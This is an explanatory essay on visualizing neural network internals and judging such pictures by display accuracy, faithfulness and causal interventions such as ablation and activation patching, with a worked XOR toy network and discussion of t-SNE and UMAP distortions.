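# Visualizing the inside of a neural network: accuracy, simplification and causal explanation

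## What there is to draw inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by doing a great deal of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Engineers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of such models. A trained network is a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what they do, so people who want to know how it works usually draw some of them.

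The word for any such drawing is visualization. It covers heatmaps, scatter plots, synthetic images and box-and-arrow diagrams, and it covers displays of a network's structure, of its activity and of the influences inside it. (Much of the literature also uses "feature visualization" in a narrow sense, for an image that a computer builds to excite one part of a network. "Optimised image" is a less confusing name for that.)

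### The parts

The smallest thing anyone usually draws is a unit, a single computing element, which most papers call a neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

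activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias)

The number that comes out is the unit's activation on that input. Weights stay put once training ends, while activations change with every input.

Units come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image network, copies of a unit do the same arithmetic at every position in the picture, and researchers call the set of copies a channel. The connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, rather than the single weight between two ordinary units.

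Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have some parts of their own. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begin by converting each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token's position to which every later part of the model adds its output. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much weight to give each available token, then copies across a weighted mixture of what the stream holds there. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position at a time and consists of ordinary units like the ones above, so "neurons" in a language model usually means the units inside its MLP layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, each block of the model does this:

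new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

At the end, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. They also point out that rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting all the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. A bar chart of the numbers in the stream would therefore mostly depict an arbitrary choice of axes. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which gives some reason to treat an individual neuron as a real part of the network.

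Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. Each of the model's MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, which makes about 459,000 in all. No picture can show everything at that scale, so whoever draws one has to decide what to leave out.

### Why single units are hard to label

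The obvious approach is to work out what each unit detects and label it. This sometimes works. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that they had found families of units that detect curves, each unit at its own angle. Their evidence was good. Both real photographs of curves and artificial curves activated the units, and when the researchers set weights by hand according to their theory of the mechanism, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

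Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar units that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and another on hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 result by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

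A unit with several meanings is called polysemantic. Polysemantic units are hard to label and even harder to diagram, because a line between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition, the packing of more concepts into a layer than the layer has units. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such detector, and the car signal is spread across several units that mostly detect dogs. Because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network can do without a separate car unit. A layer can hold many concepts this way because a space with *n* dimensions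 has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in very small networks trained on artificial data in which each concept was rarely present. Whether superposition is the main cause in large language models remains open. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic units can appear even when a layer has enough units for every concept.

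Work from 2026 suggests that researchers had been too pessimistic about how readable individual neurons are, at least in language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) scored how easily the text samples that activate one neuron can be told apart from those that activate another. When the samples came only from each neuron's strongest activations, the neurons of one of Google's Gemma models scored about as well as the units of an auxiliary model built to be readable. The scores fell noticeably when the samples covered the neurons' full range of activation, so a label that fits a neuron's strongest activations can be wrong for its weaker ones.

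Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a particular behaviour needs. Around 200 were enough for choosing between singular and plural verbs in template sentences, with the remaining MLP neurons fixed at their average values. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six that steers the model towards words starting with a vowel after "an". But when they searched for such groups across millions of prompts, the groups accounted for a single layer's contribution on only 10.3% of fresh prompts. They acknowledge that the search method may explain some of this shortfall. On present evidence, small sets of readable neurons exist but account for a minority of what the model does.

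Researchers usually get around this problem by looking at combinations of units. They multiply each unit's activation by a chosen coefficient and add up the results. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations, and a direction that tends to correspond to one concept is called a feature. A single unit that tends to correspond to one concept is the special case in which only one coefficient is nonzero. Researchers now usually find features by training an auxiliary model, such as a transcoder, on the network's activations.

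"Feature" has several meanings in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists its uses for individual neurons, directions, elements of an auxiliary model's dictionary and nodes of a circuit diagram. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it, and testing the causal requirement takes an experiment. They also warn that some concepts do not lie along a straight direction.

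### Four kinds of picture

Most visualizations draw one of four things: structure, states, preferences or influence.

A picture of structure shows a network's weights and connections, so it looks the same whatever input the network is processing. The textbook version draws circles in columns with lines between them, where the thickness or colour of a line gives the size and sign of a weight. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey of the field, calls this the most common way to draw a network. It works well on the small networks of TensorFlow Playground, a teaching website, but on large ones it turns into what the survey calls a "hairball". A picture of structure can also show a single connection in detail. Olah and colleagues drew the five-by-five grid of weights between an early curve detector and a later one, and the positive weights in the grid form a curve.

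Pictures of states show activations, on one input or on many. The simplest kind colours each word of a text according to how active a particular unit is there. The best known is probably the scatter plot, in which each dot is one input and dots are close together when the layer's activations on them are similar. In one plot that the survey reproduces, the groups of dots become easier to tell apart with each successive layer. A layer with 500 units gives each input 500 coordinates, which have to be reduced to two to fit on a page. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, note that this reduction loses a great deal of information, and the survey adds that t-SNE, a popular method for doing it, is sensitive to its settings.

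A unit's preference is what it responds to across all the inputs it might receive. The familiar way to picture it is an optimised image, which starts as noise and changes step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The optimised image for unit 4e:55 shows cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The alternative is to collect top examples, which are the real images or texts in a dataset that activate the unit most. Dey and colleagues consider pictures of single units' preferences insufficient and sometimes misleading, because units rarely fire alone.

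Influence pictures show what contributes to what. A saliency map, for instance, lays a heatmap over a photograph to show how sensitive the network's answer is to each pixel. Other influence pictures connect internal parts and trace a route from the words of a prompt to the answer. Researchers can read weights and activations directly from the network, but they need a further calculation to find influence. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction.

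One display can combine several of these kinds of picture. The survey describes diagrams that show structure by drawing each unit as a circle, and show preference by filling the circle with the images that most activate the unit. Viewers can also mistake one kind for another. For example, a grid of attention weights shows a state, but people often think it shows influence.

### A network small enough to check by hand

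All of this is easier to think about with a network that fits on one line. Take two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and three units in the middle:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)
h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
h3 = ReLU(a − b)

The output is y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3. The network has only four possible inputs, so a table can show everything it does.

| a, b | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
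| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. This function is exclusive or (XOR). Olah and colleagues report finding parts of InceptionV1 that compute it over visual properties, so it is not limited to teaching examples.

Each middle unit is easy to label. h1 counts how many inputs are on. h2 is active only when both are on. h3 is active only when *a* is on and *b* is off, but its weight into the output is 0, so y would be the same without it. The combination h1 − 2 × h2 represents "exactly one input is on", which no single middle unit does. This combination is a feature in the sense above, a direction that matches a concept. It depends on ReLU, because without ReLU the same weights would give y = 2 − a − b, which is 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are off.

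Now draw the network twice.

The first picture is the full weight diagram. It has two circles on the left, three in the middle and one on the right, joined by nine lines. The six lines on the left are equally thick because all six weights have size 1. Of these, only the line from *b* to h3 is in the colour for negative weights. A small −1 beside h2 marks its bias. On the right, the line from h2 is negative and the thickest in the diagram, so h2 stands out most. The line from h1 is positive and half as thick, and the line from h3 is labelled 0.

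The second picture shows the activations on one input, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, as brightness. h1 and h3 are equally bright, and h2 is black. Anyone using this picture to find which units produced the answer 1 would naturally point to h1 and h3 and have no reason to rank one above the other.

In both pictures, every line has the right thickness and every circle the right brightness, but the pictures give a viewer different ideas about which units matter. What must a picture get right, besides the numbers, to explain why y is 1?

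## When a picture counts as an explanation, and what it must be accurate to

An explanation answers a "why" question, and most "why" questions imply a comparison. Someone who asks why the small network outputs 1 when only *a* is on wants to know why it doesn't do something else, and the answer depends on which alternative they have in mind. Compared with the case where both inputs are off, y is 1 because *a* makes h1 active. If the comparison is with both inputs on, y is 1 because h2 is inactive. Turning *b* on too would raise h1 to 2 and h2 to 1, and the weight of −2 on h2 would cancel h1's contribution.

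In the picture that shows activations as brightness, h2 is black for this input. The colour is accurate, but nothing in the picture suggests that a black circle could be part of the reason for the answer. The picture shows the network's state without explaining its output.

### What a mechanistic explanation needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that explanations in this field must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A picture can meet some of these conditions on its own.

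An explanation is model-level if it concerns the network rather than the product around it. A chatbot, for example, combines a network with rules for choosing among the tokens the network scores, and it may also have search tools or a second model. Any drawing of weights or activations easily meets this criterion.

Ontic explanations consist of things that exist in the network. Other explanations use convenient idealisations, which may help people predict what the network will do without corresponding to anything inside it. A drawing of units and weights is ontic. Drawings of features are harder to judge because features usually come from an auxiliary model, and the drawing doesn't show whether the original network has them too.

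A causal-mechanistic explanation traces an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a purpose, as in "the heart is for pumping blood". A picture can show a chain of steps with arrows, but anyone can draw an arrow between two boxes that have no causal link. For example, an arrow from h3 to y labeled "*a* without *b*" would look reasonable even though h3 has no effect on y.

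An explanation is falsifiable only if some possible result would show it to be wrong. A picture that shows h3 as bright is compatible with anything that might happen to y when someone switches h3 off, whereas the sentence "h3 raises y" rules out some results, and one experiment refutes it. Most pictures therefore need a caption, or at least an agreed way of reading them, before anyone can test them.

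The full weight diagram of the small network contains enough information to calculate the result of every possible experiment. Researchers have equally complete information about large networks, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, but still do not understand them. They lack a shorter description that exploits regularities in what the network does. Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The sentence "h1 counts the inputs, and h2 cancels the count when it reaches two" would be a useful compression of the nine weights. How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than a rough attempt to steer a model.

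### Three standards

When people call a picture of a network accurate, they may have any of three standards in mind.

Display accuracy is how well a picture preserves the numbers behind it. A researcher can check it by comparing the picture with the recorded weights or activations, without running the network again.

A picture of a model is faithful to the extent that the claims it supports match what the model does under intervention. Intervening means setting an internal value by hand and running the rest of the model from there, so checking faithfulness requires access to the model.

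Legibility is how accurately viewers can read what a picture shows, even if the underlying data is wrong. A clear chart of the wrong numbers is still legible. Checking legibility requires testing the picture with viewers.

A picture can meet any of these standards and fail the others. The roughly eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B would fill 1.6 million pages if printed at 5,000 to a page. The printout would have perfect display accuracy, and with enough calculation it would yield a correct prediction about any intervention, but nobody could read it.

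The brightness picture of the small network is accurate and easy to read. But a viewer who takes it as a picture of what produced the answer will expect y to fall if someone sets h3 to 0, when in fact y stays at 1. Reading the picture only as a record of which units were active avoids this mistake. Faithfulness therefore depends on how someone reads a picture as well as on what is in it.

A rough sketch might show two arrows into y, one from h1 marked "raises" and one from h2 marked "lowers". The arrows are equally thick although one weight is twice the size of the other, and h3 is missing. Nobody could recover the weights from this sketch, so its display accuracy is poor. But everything it implies about interventions is true. Removing h1 lowers y whenever an input is on, removing h2 raises y when both inputs are on, and removing h3 changes nothing.

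### Matching outputs with the wrong mechanism

It is tempting to test a diagram by checking whether it gives the same answers as the network. Here is a diagram of the small network that passes:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The diagram is simpler than the network, with one unit for "only *a*" and one for "only *b*", and it gives the right output for all four inputs. The "only *a*" unit exists in the network as h3. But according to the diagram, setting h3 to 0 when only *a* is on should bring y down to 0, and in the network it has no effect on y.

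A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a surrogate or explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. They think mechanistic work should aim for explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer.

Even matching outputs on ordinary inputs may not be enough, because two models that match can still respond differently when someone changes a value inside them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, faced this problem with language models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For each prompt, they build a readable stand-in for the model and add correction terms until its outputs match the original's exactly. They warn that this does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they also compare how the two respond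 to changes in their internal values.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, a paper revised in 2026, measured what a close match in outputs can miss in ordinary prediction tasks. The main experiments used three models per dataset: a linear formula fitted to the data, a neural network trained on the same data, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. Fidelity, the match between the network *f* and the surrogate *g*, is

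λ = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the network's average output. R² is the same kind of score for predictions of the real data, with the data in place of *f*.

As a check, Eshbaugh first used a wavy curve that no straight line can follow. The network scored 0.98 on the data, while the linear formula and the surrogate each scored about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was also about −0.01. On the second dataset, medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network closely, with a fidelity of 0.92. But it scored only 0.67 on the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear formula.

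Part of this result was inevitable because, sampling error aside, no linear formula can beat the best linear fit to the data. A linear surrogate therefore cannot recover what a network gains by being nonlinear, however closely it tracks the network. This limit does not explain the drop from 0.78 to 0.67, which is surprisingly large because a network that has learned the data well should have nearly the same best linear fit as the data. It would be unwise to rely on the exact size of that drop.

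In the third, more informative experiment, Eshbaugh trained the models on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on the full range. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but the surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle (a typical error of 0.718 against 0.519) and more accurate in the top tenth (0.841 against 0.927).

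All of these scores compare outputs, and Eshbaugh did not look inside the networks. The insurance network has two layers of ReLU units, 32 in the first and 16 in the second, while the surrogate has no middle units. A bar chart of the surrogate's coefficients, with one bar per input, would be easy to read and would come from a model with 0.92 fidelity, but it would show none of the steps by which the network computes a price.

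### Does the picture preserve its numbers?

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, give tests for display accuracy that work for any kind of chart. Their idea is to compare a change in the data with the change it produces in the picture:

v(r₂(α(x))) = ω(v(r₁(x)))

Here x is the data, r₁ and r₂ are two ways of storing it in a computer, v is the method of drawing it, α is a change to the data, and ω is the resulting change in the picture. Three principles follow.

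- **Invariance.** If α changes nothing, ω must change nothing. The same data should give the same picture, however the computer happens to store them. When this fails, Kindlmann and Scheidegger say that the picture has a "hallucinator".
- **Unambiguity.** If ω changes nothing, α must have changed nothing. Different data should not give the same picture. A change in the data that viewers cannot see is a "confuser".
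- **Correspondence.** Important changes in the data should go with noticeable changes in the picture, and the other way round. One of their examples is a popular layout for network diagrams that treats connections as springs. Adding a few connections can rearrange the whole drawing even when the order of the nodes stays the same, whereas a layout that sets each node's height by its rank does not have this problem.

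A picture of a neural network can easily violate invariance and unambiguity by accident. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so a bar chart of activations usually violates invariance. When both inputs are on, the bars for the small network descend from left to right in the order h1, h2, h3, but peak in the middle in the order h2, h1, h3. A colour scale that reaches full brightness at 1 violates unambiguity, because h1 looks the same at 1 and at 2.

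Whether a change is important depends on the question. Suppose someone plots h1 alone on a line. The input (0, 0) is at one end and (1, 1) at the other, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the same point in the middle. The plot shows h1 accurately, but it corresponds badly to how the network treats its inputs, because the two inputs furthest apart produce the same output. A plot of h1 − 2 × h2 would put them at the same point.

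### Scatter plots of activations

Researchers mostly use one of three methods to reduce a layer's activations to the two dimensions of a scatter plot, and each method preserves different properties of the activations.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which the dots are most spread out, then the most spread-out direction perpendicular to that one, and uses these two as the axes of the plot. No other pair of straight axes would keep more of the overall spread, but the plot loses any variation along the remaining directions.

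The variance along an axis doesn't measure how much that axis matters to the output. When PCA is applied to the three middle units, the first axis keeps 73% of the total variance and puts (0, 0) at 0, (1, 0) at 0.80, (0, 1) at 0.87 and (1, 1) at 2.23. This is nearly the same picture as h1 alone. Again, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at opposite ends despite having the same output, even though the calculation is correct and the axis keeps most of the variance.

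The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep dots close together on the page if they were close together in the original space, but not to preserve the larger distances. UMAP links each dot to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the dots on the page so that the links there resemble the original ones as closely as possible. t-SNE has a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each dot has.

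Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true shape they knew. Several natural ways of reading the plots turned out to be wrong:

- **Size.** One of two clusters was ten times as spread out as the other. They came out about the same size, because t-SNE expands dense regions and shrinks sparse ones by design.
- **Distance.** Among three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points in each cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this well. With 200 points in each, none of the settings they tried did.
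- **Grouping.** They drew 500 random points from a single cloud with 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to contain striking clusters, none of which existed.

The cluster sizes fail unambiguity because t-SNE draws tight and loose clusters the same way. t-SNE can also fail invariance. In five runs with the same data and settings, it drew points that formed a knot as an unbroken circle twice and with various false breaks three times. However, it did separate two well-spaced clusters throughout the usual range of perplexity, and at a perplexity of 50 the runs on the knot all agreed. Comparing several settings and several runs catches many of these errors.

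The fiercest argument about such plots has been in biology, where each dot is a cell described by the activity levels of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP plots. They scored the mismatch from 0, for identical sets, to 1, for no overlap. The average was consistently above 0.7, a score at which the two sets share about 14 cells. The plots also distorted distances, so that groups of cells that were all close together in the full data looked the same as groups that were all far apart.

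Some distortion is unavoidable when a two-dimensional picture shows high-dimensional data. Chari and Pachter cite a mathematical bound by which keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That is the worst case, and data with a simple structure can need far fewer, but a flat picture has only two. Chari and Pachter also trained a program to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

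Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant comparison and got the same numbers, but objected that its measures test only distances. They found that a cell's neighbours on the page belonged to the same cell type more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time for the elephant and for PCA. Every method kept fewer than 40% of a cell's original neighbours, but with t-SNE and UMAP the replacements were usually of the same cell type.

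This defence may be circular. Biologists often define cell types by running a clustering program on the same data, and Chari and Pachter had already noted that common software uses one neighbour graph for both the clustering and the plot. The two would then tend to agree even if the groups were not real. Lause and colleagues answered by simulating cells with known types, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated them where the elephant and PCA did not. This is a good answer to the claim that the plots are as arbitrary as an elephant, but Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses and then testing these in the full data, while Chari and Pachter consider the plots counterproductive even for exploration.

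t-SNE does the same arithmetic when the data are a neural network's activations and each dot is an input. If two groups of inputs form separate clusters in the plot, that is a reason to check whether they are also separate in the full set of activations. The distance between the clusters means little. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes software that displays the distortion, which at least lets viewers see where not to trust the layout.

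Even if the islands are real, the network may not use the difference between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance, and inserting the pattern when the input lacks the property must make the model treat the input as if it had the property. A scatter plot bears only on the first criterion. In the small network, h3 perfectly separates (1, 0) from the other three inputs, but the output does not depend on h3.

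### A picture that is exact and readable

Most problems with scatter plots come from reducing many dimensions to two, but occasionally the data has only two dimensions to begin with.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers, using prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". They looked at features that are active on the equals sign. For each feature, they drew a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, both running from 0 to 99, and coloured each square by how active the feature is on that sum. They describe these operand plots as complete descriptions of the features on this domain, which is true because the grid covers all 10,000 sums.

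The plots are also easy to read once someone explains the patterns. A feature that is active when the sum is 95 gives a diagonal line. One that is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 gives an evenly spaced grid of 100 dots. A feature that depends only on the first number gives straight stripes. Numbers have a natural order, so nobody has to choose an arrangement, and similar sums are next to each other. The plots show weak activations as well as strong ones, so they avoid the problem of labels that fit only a unit's strongest examples.

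Sometimes the shape of a plot even limits what the mechanism could be. Because a unit's total before ReLU is only a weighted sum plus the bias, the totals of a unit that reads *a* and *b* directly obey

total(1, 0) + total(0, 1) = total(0, 0) + total(1, 1)

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. So no single unit of this kind can be active on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and inactive on both (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is why the small network needs both h1 and h2. Ameisen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to addition. A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but if it were computed directly from the two numbers, it would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A clean diagonal line in an operand plot is therefore evidence of at least one intermediate step.

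An operand plot only covers sums. It doesn't show whether the same feature responds to dates, prices or something unrelated to numbers, so Ameisen and colleagues use it alongside ordinary examples of text that activate the feature. The method also scales badly. Sums of three numbers from 0 to 99 would need a cube of a million cells, and ordinary sentences can't be laid out on a grid at all. Researchers have to know in advance which small set of inputs is worth covering, and they don't know this for most of what a language model does.

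The features in these plots belong to an auxiliary model that imitates parts of Claude, so the description is complete for that model, but its accuracy for Claude depends on how good the imitation is. An operand plot shows when a feature is active, but to find out how that activity affects the answer, Ameisen and colleagues had to change the features and run the model again. The equivalent plot for h3 is a two-by-two grid with a single lit square at (1, 0). It is exact, complete and readable at a glance, but it doesn't show that h3 could be deleted.

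## What it means for one part of a network to cause another's behaviour

The claim that h3 could be deleted is a prediction about what would happen if someone changed it. According to the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, all causal claims are predictions of this kind. X causes Y if setting X to a different value, while handling everything else in a specified way, would change Y. A falling barometer often comes before a storm but doesn't cause it, since pushing the needle down by hand won't bring a storm.

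The effect of one part of a network on another can depend on the state of everything else. In the small network, turning *a* on raises y from 0 to 1 if *b* is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if *b* is on. The average effect is zero, although *a* changes y every time. The claim "*a* causes y" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the value of *b*.

### Setting values and reading them

Neural networks suit this account unusually well. A researcher can run the same input twice, change one internal value the second time, and know that any difference in the output comes from that change. Medical researchers can't rerun a patient's life without the cigarettes, so they compare different people and try to rule out other differences. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats a language model's run as a structural causal model, a system of variables in which fixed rules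 compute each one from earlier ones. The prompt comes from outside the system, the activations are the variables, and overwriting an activation is the operation that Pearl writes as do(X = x). Researchers can look up which variables depend on which in the network's program, whereas in most sciences they have to guess.

Merely reading the values still shows only association. Over the four inputs, in the order of the earlier table, h3 is 0, 1, 0, 0 and y is 0, 1, 1, 0. Their covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

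covariance(h3, y) = 1/4 − (1/4 × 1/2) = 1/8

correlation(h3, y) = 0.125 / (0.433 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

For h1, whose values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the covariance is 1/2 − (1 × 1/2) = 0, so the correlation is also 0. For h2, the correlation is −0.58. Going by these numbers, h2 and h3 matter equally and h1 doesn't matter. The last three columns below show what y becomes when each unit is set to 0.

| a, b | y normally | y without h1 | y without h2 | y without h3 |
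|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

On (1, 0), removing h1 gives y = 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 instead of 1. On (1, 1), removing h2 gives y = 2 − 2 × 0 = 2 instead of 0. Removing h3 never changes y, and h3 correlates with y only because the same two inputs drive both. h1 has zero correlation with y because h1 is largest on the one input where h2 cancels it.

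Researchers run the same risk with large models when they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. An accurate probe, like separate clusters in a scatter plot, doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, cites experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations of text.

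### Ablation and patching, step by step

The simplest experiment is an ablation, which removes a component's contribution:

1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Choose a component and a replacement value. The usual choices are zero, the component's average over a dataset, and its value on a randomly chosen input.
3. Run the network on the same input again, but overwrite the component with the replacement. Everything that depends on it recomputes.
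4. Compare the two outputs. For a language model, the usual measure is the gap between the score of the correct next token and the score of a wrong one.

The result can depend on the replacement value. The average of h1 over the four inputs is 1, the same as its value on (1, 0). On that input, replacing h1 with its average therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero changes y from 1 to 0.

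Ahmad and colleagues put all such replacements on one scale, which they call the dose. Take two inputs on which a component has the values v₁ and v₂, and let m be the midpoint between them. Setting the component to v while the network runs on the first input is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (v₂ − v₁)

A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. For h1 on (1, 0) and (0, 0), v₁ is 1, v₂ is 0 and m is 0.5. Setting h1 to zero is a dose of −1, a complete swap. Setting it to its average, which is 1, is a dose of +1, which changes nothing. In the language models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, zero and average ablations gave different doses on different prompts, though no one had chosen those doses.

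Patching makes the comparison explicit by taking the replacement from a second input that the researcher picks. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model continues with "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved Eiffel Tower value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to affect which city the model names, at least in this context. Researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and pairs of prompts, and usually plot the results as a line across the layers.

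*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention. The last of these also appears in work on whether simplified diagrams are true of a model.

### Four things an arrow can mean

An arrow from h1 to y in a diagram could mean that the output needs h1, that h1 is enough to produce the output, that h1 acts on y directly, or that some influence reaches y through h1. Testing each of these claims requires a different experiment.

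To test necessity, start with an input that produces the behaviour (the "clean" input) and overwrite the component with its value from an input that doesn't. Researchers call this noising. To test sufficiency, do the reverse: start with the other input and insert the component's clean value, which is called denoising in the literature. If M is the component,

loss from noising = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with M from other)

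gain from denoising = Y(other, with M from clean) − Y(other)

With (1, 0) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the other input, h1 passes both tests. Noising takes y from 1 to 0, and denoising takes it from 0 to 1. The two changes are always the same size in this network because y is a weighted sum of the middle units. In a language model, later layers process the sum in nonlinear ways, so the two changes can be very different.

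The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Heads in one group, the name movers, write the correct name to the output.

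In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on every head. Inserting the clean activation of one name mover widened the score gap by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Removing the same head from a clean run narrowed the gap by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. Heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. The model did worse without them, but inserting one into a prompt with no repeated name had almost no effect, because the other heads had no repeated name to act on.

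The agreement between the two rankings depends on the prompts. Their correlation was 0.996 for singular and plural verbs, where the two prompts differ by one word, but only 0.15 for the names task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts are less similar. A diagram of "the important heads" could therefore look quite different depending on which test its makers ran.

The same distinction applies to whole circuits, which are sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. In the standard test, researchers patch everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Circuit papers call the resulting score faithfulness, but it measures only whether the circuit is sufficient, which is narrower than faithfulness in the sense used here. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds a necessity check, which removes the circuit and leaves the rest, and also tests whether a random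 set of connections of the same size would do as well. On seven behaviours of GPT-2 small, removing the circuit almost eliminated the behaviour, and the random sets failed to reproduce it.

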